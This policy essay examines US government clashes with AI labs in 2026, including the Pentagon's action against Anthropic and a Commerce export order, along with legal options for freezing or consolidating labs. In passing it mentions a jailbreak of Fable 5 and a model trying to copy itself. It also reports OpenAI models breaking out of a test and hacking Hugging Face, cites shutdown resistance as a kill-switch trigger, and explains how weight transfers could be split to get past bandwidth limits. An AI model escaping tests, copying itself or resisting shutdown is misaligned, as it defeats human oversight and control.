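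The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir about the use of Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this.

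In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable to run weapons alone. He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused the demand but offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. If both sides meant what they wrote, they disagreed more about who should decide on the two uses than about the uses themselves.

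Quartz reported that on Friday morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top technology official, told Bloomberg he was open to more talks until the deadline. The deadline was 5 p.m., according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At 3:47 p.m., with 73 minutes left, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Trump's post made it harder for companies to count on having all the time the next deadline gives them.

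Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memo calling the company an unacceptable risk.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On August 27 she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had broken the statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has installed it. The government's only written rationale was Michael's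 four-page memo, which he finished after Trump and Hegseth had posted their decisions.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute, passed in 2018, covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

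The judges also disagreed about whether the government had to warn Anthropic first. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government penalized it, and that officials had shown no urgent need to act. The Washington majority thought a hearing afterwards was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. If that view stands, it will help any official who wants to act against a lab without warning.

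For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defense work, though ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

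### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied anywhere in the world and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organizations could use it.

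In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times). Anthropic couldn't work out in time which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

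Three days later Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. On June 26 the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls.

Anthropic offered its own explanation on the first night, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had described the method only verbally. It essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, had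 alerted officials to a possible jailbreak. The two explanations are compatible, since Amazon's tip could have prompted the government's concern.

Officials may have acted on secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos, though the Cairo Review considers this unlikely to have been the main reason. Some people will suspect retaliation because the letter came less than four months after the Pentagon dispute, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

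The government has said much less. An official confirmed the order existed, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The laws Lutnick cited suggest a worry about foreign militaries, which fits all of these explanations. A company that doesn't know what provoked an order can't tell how to avoid another.

### A threat and an order compared

| | Pentagon, February and March | Commerce Department, June |
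|---|---|---|
| Warning | About three days | None |
| Official reasons | Public and detailed, though Lin rejected them | None |
| Anthropic's first response | Negotiated, then published its refusal | Switched both models off |
| Who lost access at once | Many federal agencies | Every user of the two models |
| Result by December 2026 | Partly in force, with litigation continuing | Lifted after 18 days |

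The February warning let Anthropic make its case to the public and let Amodei and Michael keep exchanging drafts. It also helped the company in court, because a judge could read the angry statements Trump and Hegseth had written, so an official who noticed this might prefer to give no reasons next time.

Anthropic is not known to have moved or released its weights in either episode. This is only weak evidence that labs tolerate pressure, because nobody was trying to take the weights. In February the company risked losing customers, and perhaps control over how one customer used Claude, and sending a copy of the model abroad would not have prevented either loss.

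The June order is some evidence that surprise works well when officials only want a company to stop doing something. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but still obeyed it within hours. However, Anthropic's engineers switched the models off, and officials planning a takeover couldn't rely on the same help from people who were about to lose their company.

The lack of notice also made the order's effect much broader than Lutnick's letter required. The letter restricted foreigners, but Americans lost access too. In a note on Mondaq, a law firm called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and warned businesses that software they had built around Fable 5 might stop working. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have been able to check at least its business customers and keep some of them connected.

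### Would companies still report their problems?

Much of what the US government knows about frontier models comes from labs that chose to share it. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. The US government still restricted the model afterward, over what Anthropic described as a minor flaw. An executive at another lab might conclude that giving the government early access does not protect a lab.

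So far, though, labs have kept cooperating. In April, while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic briefed officials on an early version of Mythos and gave government partners access to it. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The Cairo Review adds that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and constant consultation before big launches. This kind of cooperation can continue even after labs lose trust in the government, because officials would notice if it stopped.

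A lab that fears an unexplained order has a reason to keep quiet if its engineers discover that a model has tried to copy itself, or that a thief nearly reached the weights. Nobody outside the lab would notice, because officials wouldn't know to expect a report. The Amazon story could make this worse. If a supplier's tip did lead to the June order, labs may start telling their suppliers less, although suppliers are often best placed to help with a security problem.

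The Pentagon dispute might also discourage labs from adding safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, made this argument to the appeals court in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a designation. Anthropic itself argues that US firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

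Ordinary software companies have reason to worry too. The National Law Review suggests that a supplier might count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and says it leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Investors have been much calmer. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it. In the thought experiment by jhallard, the former lab engineer, a public fight with the government instead scares investors so badly that the lab can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, even before anyone has seized its chips. The contract at stake for Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.02% of its valuation, so investors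 may have thought that the company could do without the Pentagon. Their calm over a lost contract is weak evidence of how they would react to a takeover, which would threaten their whole investment.

### The researchers the next morning

The best evidence of how quickly a lab's staff can organize comes from OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning the employees or the company's main investor, Microsoft. By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped fire Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for Altman to return, and most of the board left.

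OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it had to reinstate him within five days because it needed the people it had surprised. It also never gave them a clear reason for firing him, so they had to guess, much as Anthropic did after Lutnick's letter.

A government that consolidated every American lab would have one advantage over OpenAI's board. The OpenAI employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them all, and after a full consolidation no independent American lab could make that offer. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A government that matched the labs' pay might keep many of their staff.

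A forced consolidation would probably not keep all of the labs' staff. Some could join foreign labs or leave the field, and the richest don't need another job. In jhallard's scenario, people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, but there is no mass walkout. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Their colleagues then spend weeks learning to run systems that only those researchers understood. This is one engineer's invented scenario, but officials would find a slow decline like this harder to detect, and harder to resolve by negotiation, than a signed letter from staff.

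Surprise makes the first day harder because officials would need the staff's help immediately. With a month's notice, the government could offer contracts and answer questions beforehand. But staff could also use that month to organize against the consolidation, or foreign employers could recruit them, so notice would help mainly with people who were undecided.

A merged lab under military security rules could also permanently exclude foreign researchers like those the June order cut off, including some who would gladly have stayed.

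### Allies who depend on American models

The June order made no exception for allies. As worded, it required the same license for a British official as for a Chinese one. The rule also applied to British staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release.

Lutnick soon traveled with Trump to a Group of Seven summit in France, where the leaders of several affected countries could complain in person. None of them could have built a substitute in 18 days. Any effect on their plans will be hard to separate from older worries about relying on American technology. In March 2025, for example, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and Portugal's defense minister publicly questioned buying American fighter jets.

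An ally with such worries could ask Washington for guaranteed access, pay for a model of its own, or run a model that Washington couldn't cut off because its weights are already public. The Cairo Review points out that many of these public models are Chinese, and argues that each new use of American leverage over the labs makes such models more attractive. If so, a surprise meant to protect America's lead could push its allies toward China, its main competitor.

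A sudden consolidation would alarm allies more than an 18-day interruption would. A country whose hospitals and ministries used AI from several American labs would learn from the news that all of its suppliers now answered to one president. Some allies might accept this if it came with a treaty, since a treaty would bind the government, whereas a company can cancel a service. But to negotiate a treaty beforehand, the government would have to tell dozens of foreign officials about the plan. If it waited until afterwards, it would be asking allies to trust its promises just after it had surprised them.

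### How a merger might look from Beijing

An American president might merge the labs so that they could slow down and work more carefully. But if the merger suddenly put the country's best models, researchers and chips under one command, after months of secret preparation, China's leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States was trying to develop AI faster.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) why this mistake could be dangerous. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to sole control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would sabotage the project without waiting to learn how the rival meant to use it. It would probably start with cyberattacks and bomb data centers if those failed. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of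 mutual assured destruction. They advise against an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect China would detect it and try to stop it.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who favor a race believe that the winner would gain decisive military superiority, but if so, the loser has good reason to attack before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer to hold back if each were confident that the other would too. A secretly prepared merger would damage that confidence, even if its purpose was restraint.

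China already has some grounds for suspicion. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It argues that if Washington treats AI only as an advantage to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between a lab and the US government as part of a plan to contain China.

Openness also has risks, because a public debate about merging the labs would give China months to steal weights, plan sabotage or prepare a merger of its own. Hendrycks and his coauthors may also overestimate how easily a state could detect or disable a rival's project, in which case a sudden merger would be less likely to provoke an attack. China might instead hurry its own labs, which would defeat the purpose of an American slowdown. The president could warn Beijing privately an hour before the takeover, but Beijing's trust in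 his assurances would depend on his reputation for keeping them.

### Why one surprise makes the next one harder

Governments and AI labs are in what game theorists call a repeated game, in which the same parties keep facing the same kind of choice and can learn from what the others did last time. A surprise may work well at the time and still make labs more suspicious for years.

In an invented example, a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that it faces a government that likes to act by surprise. Such a government would issue an unannounced order in half of all years, while a more open government would do so in one year out of twenty. After one surprise order, the lab should raise its estimate from 20% to 71%. If no more surprise orders follow, the estimate falls to 57% after one year, then to 41%, 27% and 16%, so it takes four years to drop back below 20%.

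The order wouldn't have to involve a takeover to have this effect. If a lab was already almost suspicious enough to move its assets, an order about an export license could be enough to make it do so. If officials then noticed the lab opening accounts abroad, they would have reason to plan even more secretly, which would confirm the lab's suspicions. Savers can react the same way, and in Mexico money kept leaving for years after the surprise of 1982.

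After consolidation, there would be no independent labs left to distrust the government. This gives labs a reason to worry, because a government that expects no further dealings with them has little to lose by breaking its word. But chipmakers, drug companies and foreign investors would see how it treated the labs, and the government would want their cooperation for decades.

A better reply from defenders of secrecy is that an open threat also destroys trust, and does so every day until somebody removes it. A lab that knows the government may take it over has to consider this in every hiring decision and negotiation. The events of 2026 give this argument some support. The Pentagon made its threat openly, and the day before the deadline Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Nine months later the two sides were still in court. After the unannounced June order, Anthropic called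 the matter a misunderstanding, met officials within three days and had its models back by July 1. The comparison isn't a fair test of openness, because the Pentagon's penalties were meant to be permanent, but it doesn't support the idea that announcing a threat keeps relations friendly.

A public threat probably does less harm if a company can tell what would trigger it. Hegseth's demand met this condition, since Anthropic knew which two restrictions it would have to drop. More recent threats have been vaguer. Michael, now a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on Fable 5 for weeks when Lutnick's letter arrived,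 so a lab trying to avoid these penalties would have trouble knowing how much cooperation was enough.

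## Can labs be kept from moving first without a secret plan?

A government that publishes its power to take over AI labs can still try to stop them from acting on the warning. It could freeze their assets while the legislature debates, cancel the benefit of any late move, keep only the date of a takeover secret, or watch the labs closely enough to catch a move in progress. Governments already use these methods on landowners, taxpayers and banks.

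### Freezing first and debating afterwards

In 1981 the planning agency for Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land around the lake while it wrote new rules. Runoff from development was feeding algae that clouded the water. The ban lasted 32 months. Landowners sued, arguing that the agency had taken their property for that period and owed them compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three. It held that a temporary ban on building is not automatically a taking, and that courts have to weigh the circumstances, including how long the ban lasts.

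Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that if planners had to give up such bans, owners would hurry to build before the new rules arrived. He also suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of bans longer than a year. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, partly because he thought the owners had in fact lost the use of their land for almost six years.

California lets a city impose a building freeze without the usual notice and hearing if four-fifths of its council agree. The freeze lapses after 45 days unless the council holds a hearing and votes to extend it, up to a total of two years.

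English judges can freeze money in a similar way. In 1975 the owners of a ship called the Mareva feared that a company that owed them money would empty its London bank account before trial. The Court of Appeal froze the account without telling the company first. Anyone who asks for such an order today must tell the judge about any facts that count against it, and must normally promise to pay for the damage if the order turns out to be unjustified. The other side gets a hearing soon afterwards. US federal judges have less freedom. In 1999 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they can't freeze a defendant's assets merely to protect a future award of damages. They can issue a temporary restraining order without notice, but it normally lasts 14 days at most and can be extended once for the same length of time.

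A standstill order on an AI lab would work like these freezes, banning the lab from copying its weights to new places, publishing them or selling its subsidiaries while Congress decided what to do. But a lab could copy its weights within half an hour of hearing of the order, whereas nobody at Lake Tahoe could have built a house that quickly. Freezing orders on money work partly because they bind the bank, which has no reason to help its customer break the law. An order on a lab should therefore reach its cloud companies first. On machines the lab runs itself, the order would depend on people with a strong motive to disobey.

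*Tahoe-Sierra* also gives the government less protection than its 32-month moratorium suggests. Land keeps most of its value during a building ban, but a frontier model may fall behind its rivals within a few months. A ban on selling access to a model could destroy much of its value in that time, and a court might treat this as a taking. A ban that only stopped the lab from moving the weights would be much easier to defend, because the lab could keep serving its customers.

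### Backdating the rule

In the early 2000s some American companies cut their taxes by moving their legal home to places like Bermuda, while their managers and shareholders stayed put. Congress passed a law against this in October 2004, but applied it to moves completed after March 4, 2003. The United States would keep taxing the new parent company as an American one if the old shareholders still owned at least 80% of it. A company that had hurried to move in the intervening 19 months had spent money on a move that didn't cut its taxes.

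The Supreme Court has given Congress considerable room to backdate laws. A 1986 tax law accidentally gave estates a large deduction for selling shares to a company's employee ownership plan, even if they had bought the shares only to do that. That December, Jerry Carlton, the executor of one estate, bought 1.5 million shares in the phone company MCI and sold them to MCI's employee plan two days later. The estate lost about $630,000 on the shares but saved $2.5 million in tax. Congress removed the deduction a year later, with effect from the start. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Court upheld the change even though Carlton had followed the law as written, noting that Congress had acted promptly and had reached back only slightly more than a year.

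A consolidation law could similarly cancel any sale of subsidiaries or patents made after the day the bill appeared, and value the labs for compensation as of that day. Rushing to train a stronger model would then not raise a lab's compensation. In the earlier invented example, a lab paid 20 to move its assets and avoid a loss of 100. With backdating, that move would not be worth making if the lab thought the government had more than an 80% chance of undoing it. If the move cost only 5, the lab would have to think the chance was above 95%.

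A retroactive rule would have almost no chance of working on published weights. A tax deduction or a legal home is worth something only if the state recognizes it, but a published model runs on anyone's hardware. Congress could tax away any profits from the publication, though there might be none, and it could not make the publication a crime afterwards because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. A copy in another country is only slightly easier to reach, since a judge there would have to agree to enforce the American rule. A ban therefore has to be in place before anyone publishes the weights or sends them abroad.

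### Publishing the power but not the date

Governments regularly take over failing banks under public rules without announcing the date in advance. US law classifies banks by how much capital they have, and regulators generally have to put a bank under government control within 90 days if its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less. The largest banks must also write plans, known as living wills, for winding themselves up quickly. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's eight biggest banks as not credible.

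When a bank is about to fail, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures its deposits, starts looking for a buyer. It values the bank's loans and invites other banks to bid once they have signed confidentiality agreements. The failing bank's managers usually know it is in trouble and often help assemble the files, but its customers and most of its staff are not told. In the week before the bank closes, dozens of FDIC employees quietly check into nearby hotels.

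On Friday, after the branches have closed, the authority that licensed the bank shuts it down and hands it to the FDIC. The waiting team walks in, tells the staff about the closure, takes control of the vault and computer systems, and asks most employees to work through the weekend. Together they balance the accounts as of closing time. On Monday morning the branches open under the buyer's name, and customers can keep using their cards and checks.

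| Stage | Equivalent for an AI lab | What would be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | A model passes a stated danger threshold, or a lab breaks a security rule | Experts disagree about how to measure danger |
| Plan filed by the firm | A list of every copy of the weights, the accounts that can copy them and the staff needed to run them | The list goes out of date quickly, and a lab could leave something out |
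| Confidential search for a buyer | Choosing who will run the merged lab | The candidates work at the labs |
| Friday evening entry | Cloud companies lock the accounts before officials enter the building | Labs never close, and some copies are abroad |
| Weekend accounting | Checking each copy against the list | It could take weeks |
| Monday reopening | Customers keep their access under new management | Staff may have resigned |

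The filed plan would be the most useful of these to borrow. Officials planning in secret would have to guess where a lab keeps its weights, but under a published law they could require the lab to tell them and test its answer in a drill.

Two bank failures in March 2023 show how the method can break down. On Thursday, March 9, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, and they tried to withdraw far more the next day. Regulators couldn't wait for Friday evening, so they closed the bank that morning without a buyer. For Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, the Swiss authorities had a published procedure and a resolution plan on file, but the government feared that using the plan would spread the panic. Instead, it improvised a merger in a weekend, issuing an emergency ordinance that let the rival bank UBS take over Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders.

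Bank resolution also depends on two conditions that labs don't meet. A failing bank's shareholders have already lost most of their money, so they have less reason to resist, as with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. And deposit insurance gives customers a reason to leave their money in the bank. The closest equivalent for labs would be a law, published before any consolidation, that guarantees investors a fair price and staff a contract.

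### Watching for a move

Most rules that would reveal a preemptive move also have other purposes. For example, many members of Congress worry that China is stealing model weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require labs to prevent such theft before training more powerful models. A lab would then have to record every copy of its weights, require two people to approve each new copy, and limit how fast data can leave the machines. These rules would also hinder a chief executive who wanted to send a copy abroad.

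Limiting connection speeds could make a model much slower to send. The two-terabyte model described earlier takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. At 10 megabits a second, it would take more than 18 days, long enough for somebody to notice. A lab could put that limit on the machines that store backups. But the servers that answer customers need faster connections, and someone who controlled a thousand of them could send a small piece of the model from each.

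Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required some of this reporting. Companies would have had to report their safety test results and how they protected their weights. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The labs asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

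The measures that replaced it are mostly voluntary, like the 30-day review in Trump's June order. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would set up a testing framework but leave incident reporting voluntary. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told senators in September that companies and the government should tell the public more about incidents and safeguards. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that several senators agreed.

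Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a more intrusive approach, according to Ya Libnan. He asked Congress to consider placing evaluators inside the labs, along with independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one. Evaluators working inside a lab would have a fair chance of noticing an unusual transfer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help big companies because small ones can't afford to comply. That is a reasonable objection to making every AI company host evaluators, but it is weaker if the rule covers only a handful of labs.

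Seeing a move doesn't stop it, though. An evaluator who noticed a copy leaving at noon would need to call someone who could block it by 12:27. Visibility is therefore much more useful when officials also have a standstill power. It also depends on honest reporting, and a lab might start leaving things out if it expected officials to use its reports to plan a takeover.

### What the public drafts would do

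The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the only one of the main drafts to mention nationalization. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. If superintelligent AI seemed likely to arise, the program would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department would send Congress its first recommendations within 360 days and update them every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

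S. 2938 calls for a public study of nationalization but does not authorize it. Its ban on deployment would matter sooner. No developer could release an advanced system, including by publishing a model openly, without complying with the bill's program. The fine is at least $1 million a day, and a year at that minimum would come to about 0.04% of Anthropic's reported valuation. Because the bill defines release as access outside the developer's custody, a lab could probably send its weights to its own foreign office without breaking the rule.

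The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals with emergencies. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their models down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

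This falls slightly short of a standstill power. The company would have to preserve its weights, but the bill doesn't stop it from making another copy, and keeping one in Switzerland would arguably comply. The triggers also concern what a model does, so a lab's decision to move its weights wouldn't set one off. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the law would have covered the breach that prompted it, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

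Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill for other reasons. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to use it fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is well founded for an attack that takes minutes, but it matters less for a debate about a takeover, where the freeze has to hold for weeks.

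In the policy essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI say the government should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. The government would collect information, hire experts, protect whistleblowers and write if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. They argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger will start too late. Because AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they think almost any amount of public money would be worth spending on preparation, even with a 95% chance of wasting it.

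Winter and Bullock don't advocate a takeover. They argue that if the government ends up running a huge AI project, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, it will run it better with trained staff and good information. People who fear such a project should want the same preparation, because officials with other options are less likely to seize the labs in a panic. The argument is appealing, but the preparation could also make a takeover easier, since technicians who know how to inspect a lab also know most of what they would need to take it over. A suspicious lab could treat their hiring as a warning.

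The essay also shows why it matters how triggers are drafted. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The House bill also starts with a threshold of $100 million of computing power, but it requires the secretary to revise the definitions every year.

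Neither bill has become law. In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, but House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules and Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House bill was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed dies and has to be reintroduced. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

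The next Congress will be friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest House post. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks shutdown powers and incident reporting might attract majorities that large, though he is less sure of this than of support for chip export controls.

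### A standstill order from hour 0 to day 30

Suppose Congress has passed a standstill law that borrows some of its review steps from the House bill, and officials believe a lab has met one of the published triggers. They take their evidence to a judge, who approves the order in private.

At hour 0 the cloud companies receive the order and disable copying from the lab's accounts. Inspectors already working at the lab's own data center disable copying there. The chief executive gets the order only after both steps are done. The lab may not copy its weights to new machines, publish them, sell subsidiaries or delete records. It may keep serving customers, paying staff and doing research on its existing machines. Congressional leaders learn of the order within the hour, and the president publishes it that evening.

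On day 1 the lab's lawyers go before the judge, who has so far heard only the government's side. They might persuade the judge to narrow the order, for example by allowing routine backups. Under the House bill's procedure, the lab would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, while the order stayed in force. No reply would count as a refusal, so the lab would have an answer by day 7 and could challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. A standstill law could instead end the order if the secretary didn't reply, which would give officials a reason to answer. On day 14, the usual limit for a restraining order without notice, the judge would hold a full hearing with evidence from both sides.

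The order lapses on day 30 unless Congress has voted to extend it. The House bill, by contrast, sets no expiry date for an emergency order, and it requires a report to Congress without setting a deadline for it. Automatic expiry matters because, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could end the order early only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

Forty-one senators could block an extension by refusing to end debate, so the law should guarantee a majority vote by a fixed day. It would also have to recall members, because Congress might be in recess. In the fall of 2026 the House planned a six-week recess, longer than the whole order would last. The law should also bar the president from issuing a second order on day 31 based on the same facts.

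If Congress extended the freeze, it could debate consolidation while the weights stayed in place. If it refused, the inspectors would unlock the accounts and the lab would carry on. *Tahoe-Sierra* suggests that the Constitution might not require compensation for such a short freeze, but paying for proven losses would discourage officials from freezing labs casually.

### Would debating the law start the rush?

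Congress can't pass a standstill law without the labs first learning that it is considering one. Landowners in North Carolina drained wetlands at 15 to 20 times the normal rate when regulators had only proposed stricter rules, and a lab can act much faster than landowners who have to dig ditches.

One reply is that the labs have already been warned, because Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has mentioned nationalization since September 2025. No lab is known to have moved its weights in response, but the labs had little reason to think the bill would pass soon.

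A better reply is that an open law can change the lab's calculation in ways a secret plan can't. Suppose the debate raises the lab's estimate of the monthly takeover risk from 0.5% to 2%. In the earlier example, the lab would then move, because its threshold was 1.1%. It would not move if penalties for moving had already raised that threshold to 3.9%. Congress should therefore pass the rules against moving weights before it debates consolidation.

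The law could also reduce what the lab stands to lose. If guaranteed compensation cut the loss from 100 to 30, the three-month move at a cost of 20 would never be worthwhile, however likely the lab thought a takeover was. A secret plan can't reassure anyone this way, because nobody has heard its terms. The lab would have to believe the guarantee, so Congress would do better to put the money in a fund or give investors a right to sue than to rely on a promise. Compensation would do less to deter quick copying. If a copy takes almost no time and costs 5, compensation would raise the threshold only from 0.2% a month to about 0.8%.

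If officials passed the security rules first, presenting them as protection against Chinese theft while privately treating them as preparation for a takeover, they would be running a secret and slow consolidation. Labs might guess this and resist rules they would otherwise accept. To avoid this, the rules would have to be worth having even without a takeover, and their sponsors would have to admit that the rules would make one easier.

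Labs could still move first during the weeks in which Congress debates the first security bill. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by requiring a license to send weights abroad, as it did for access to Anthropic's models in June. But a researcher who wanted to publish the weights on principle could still do so during those weeks.
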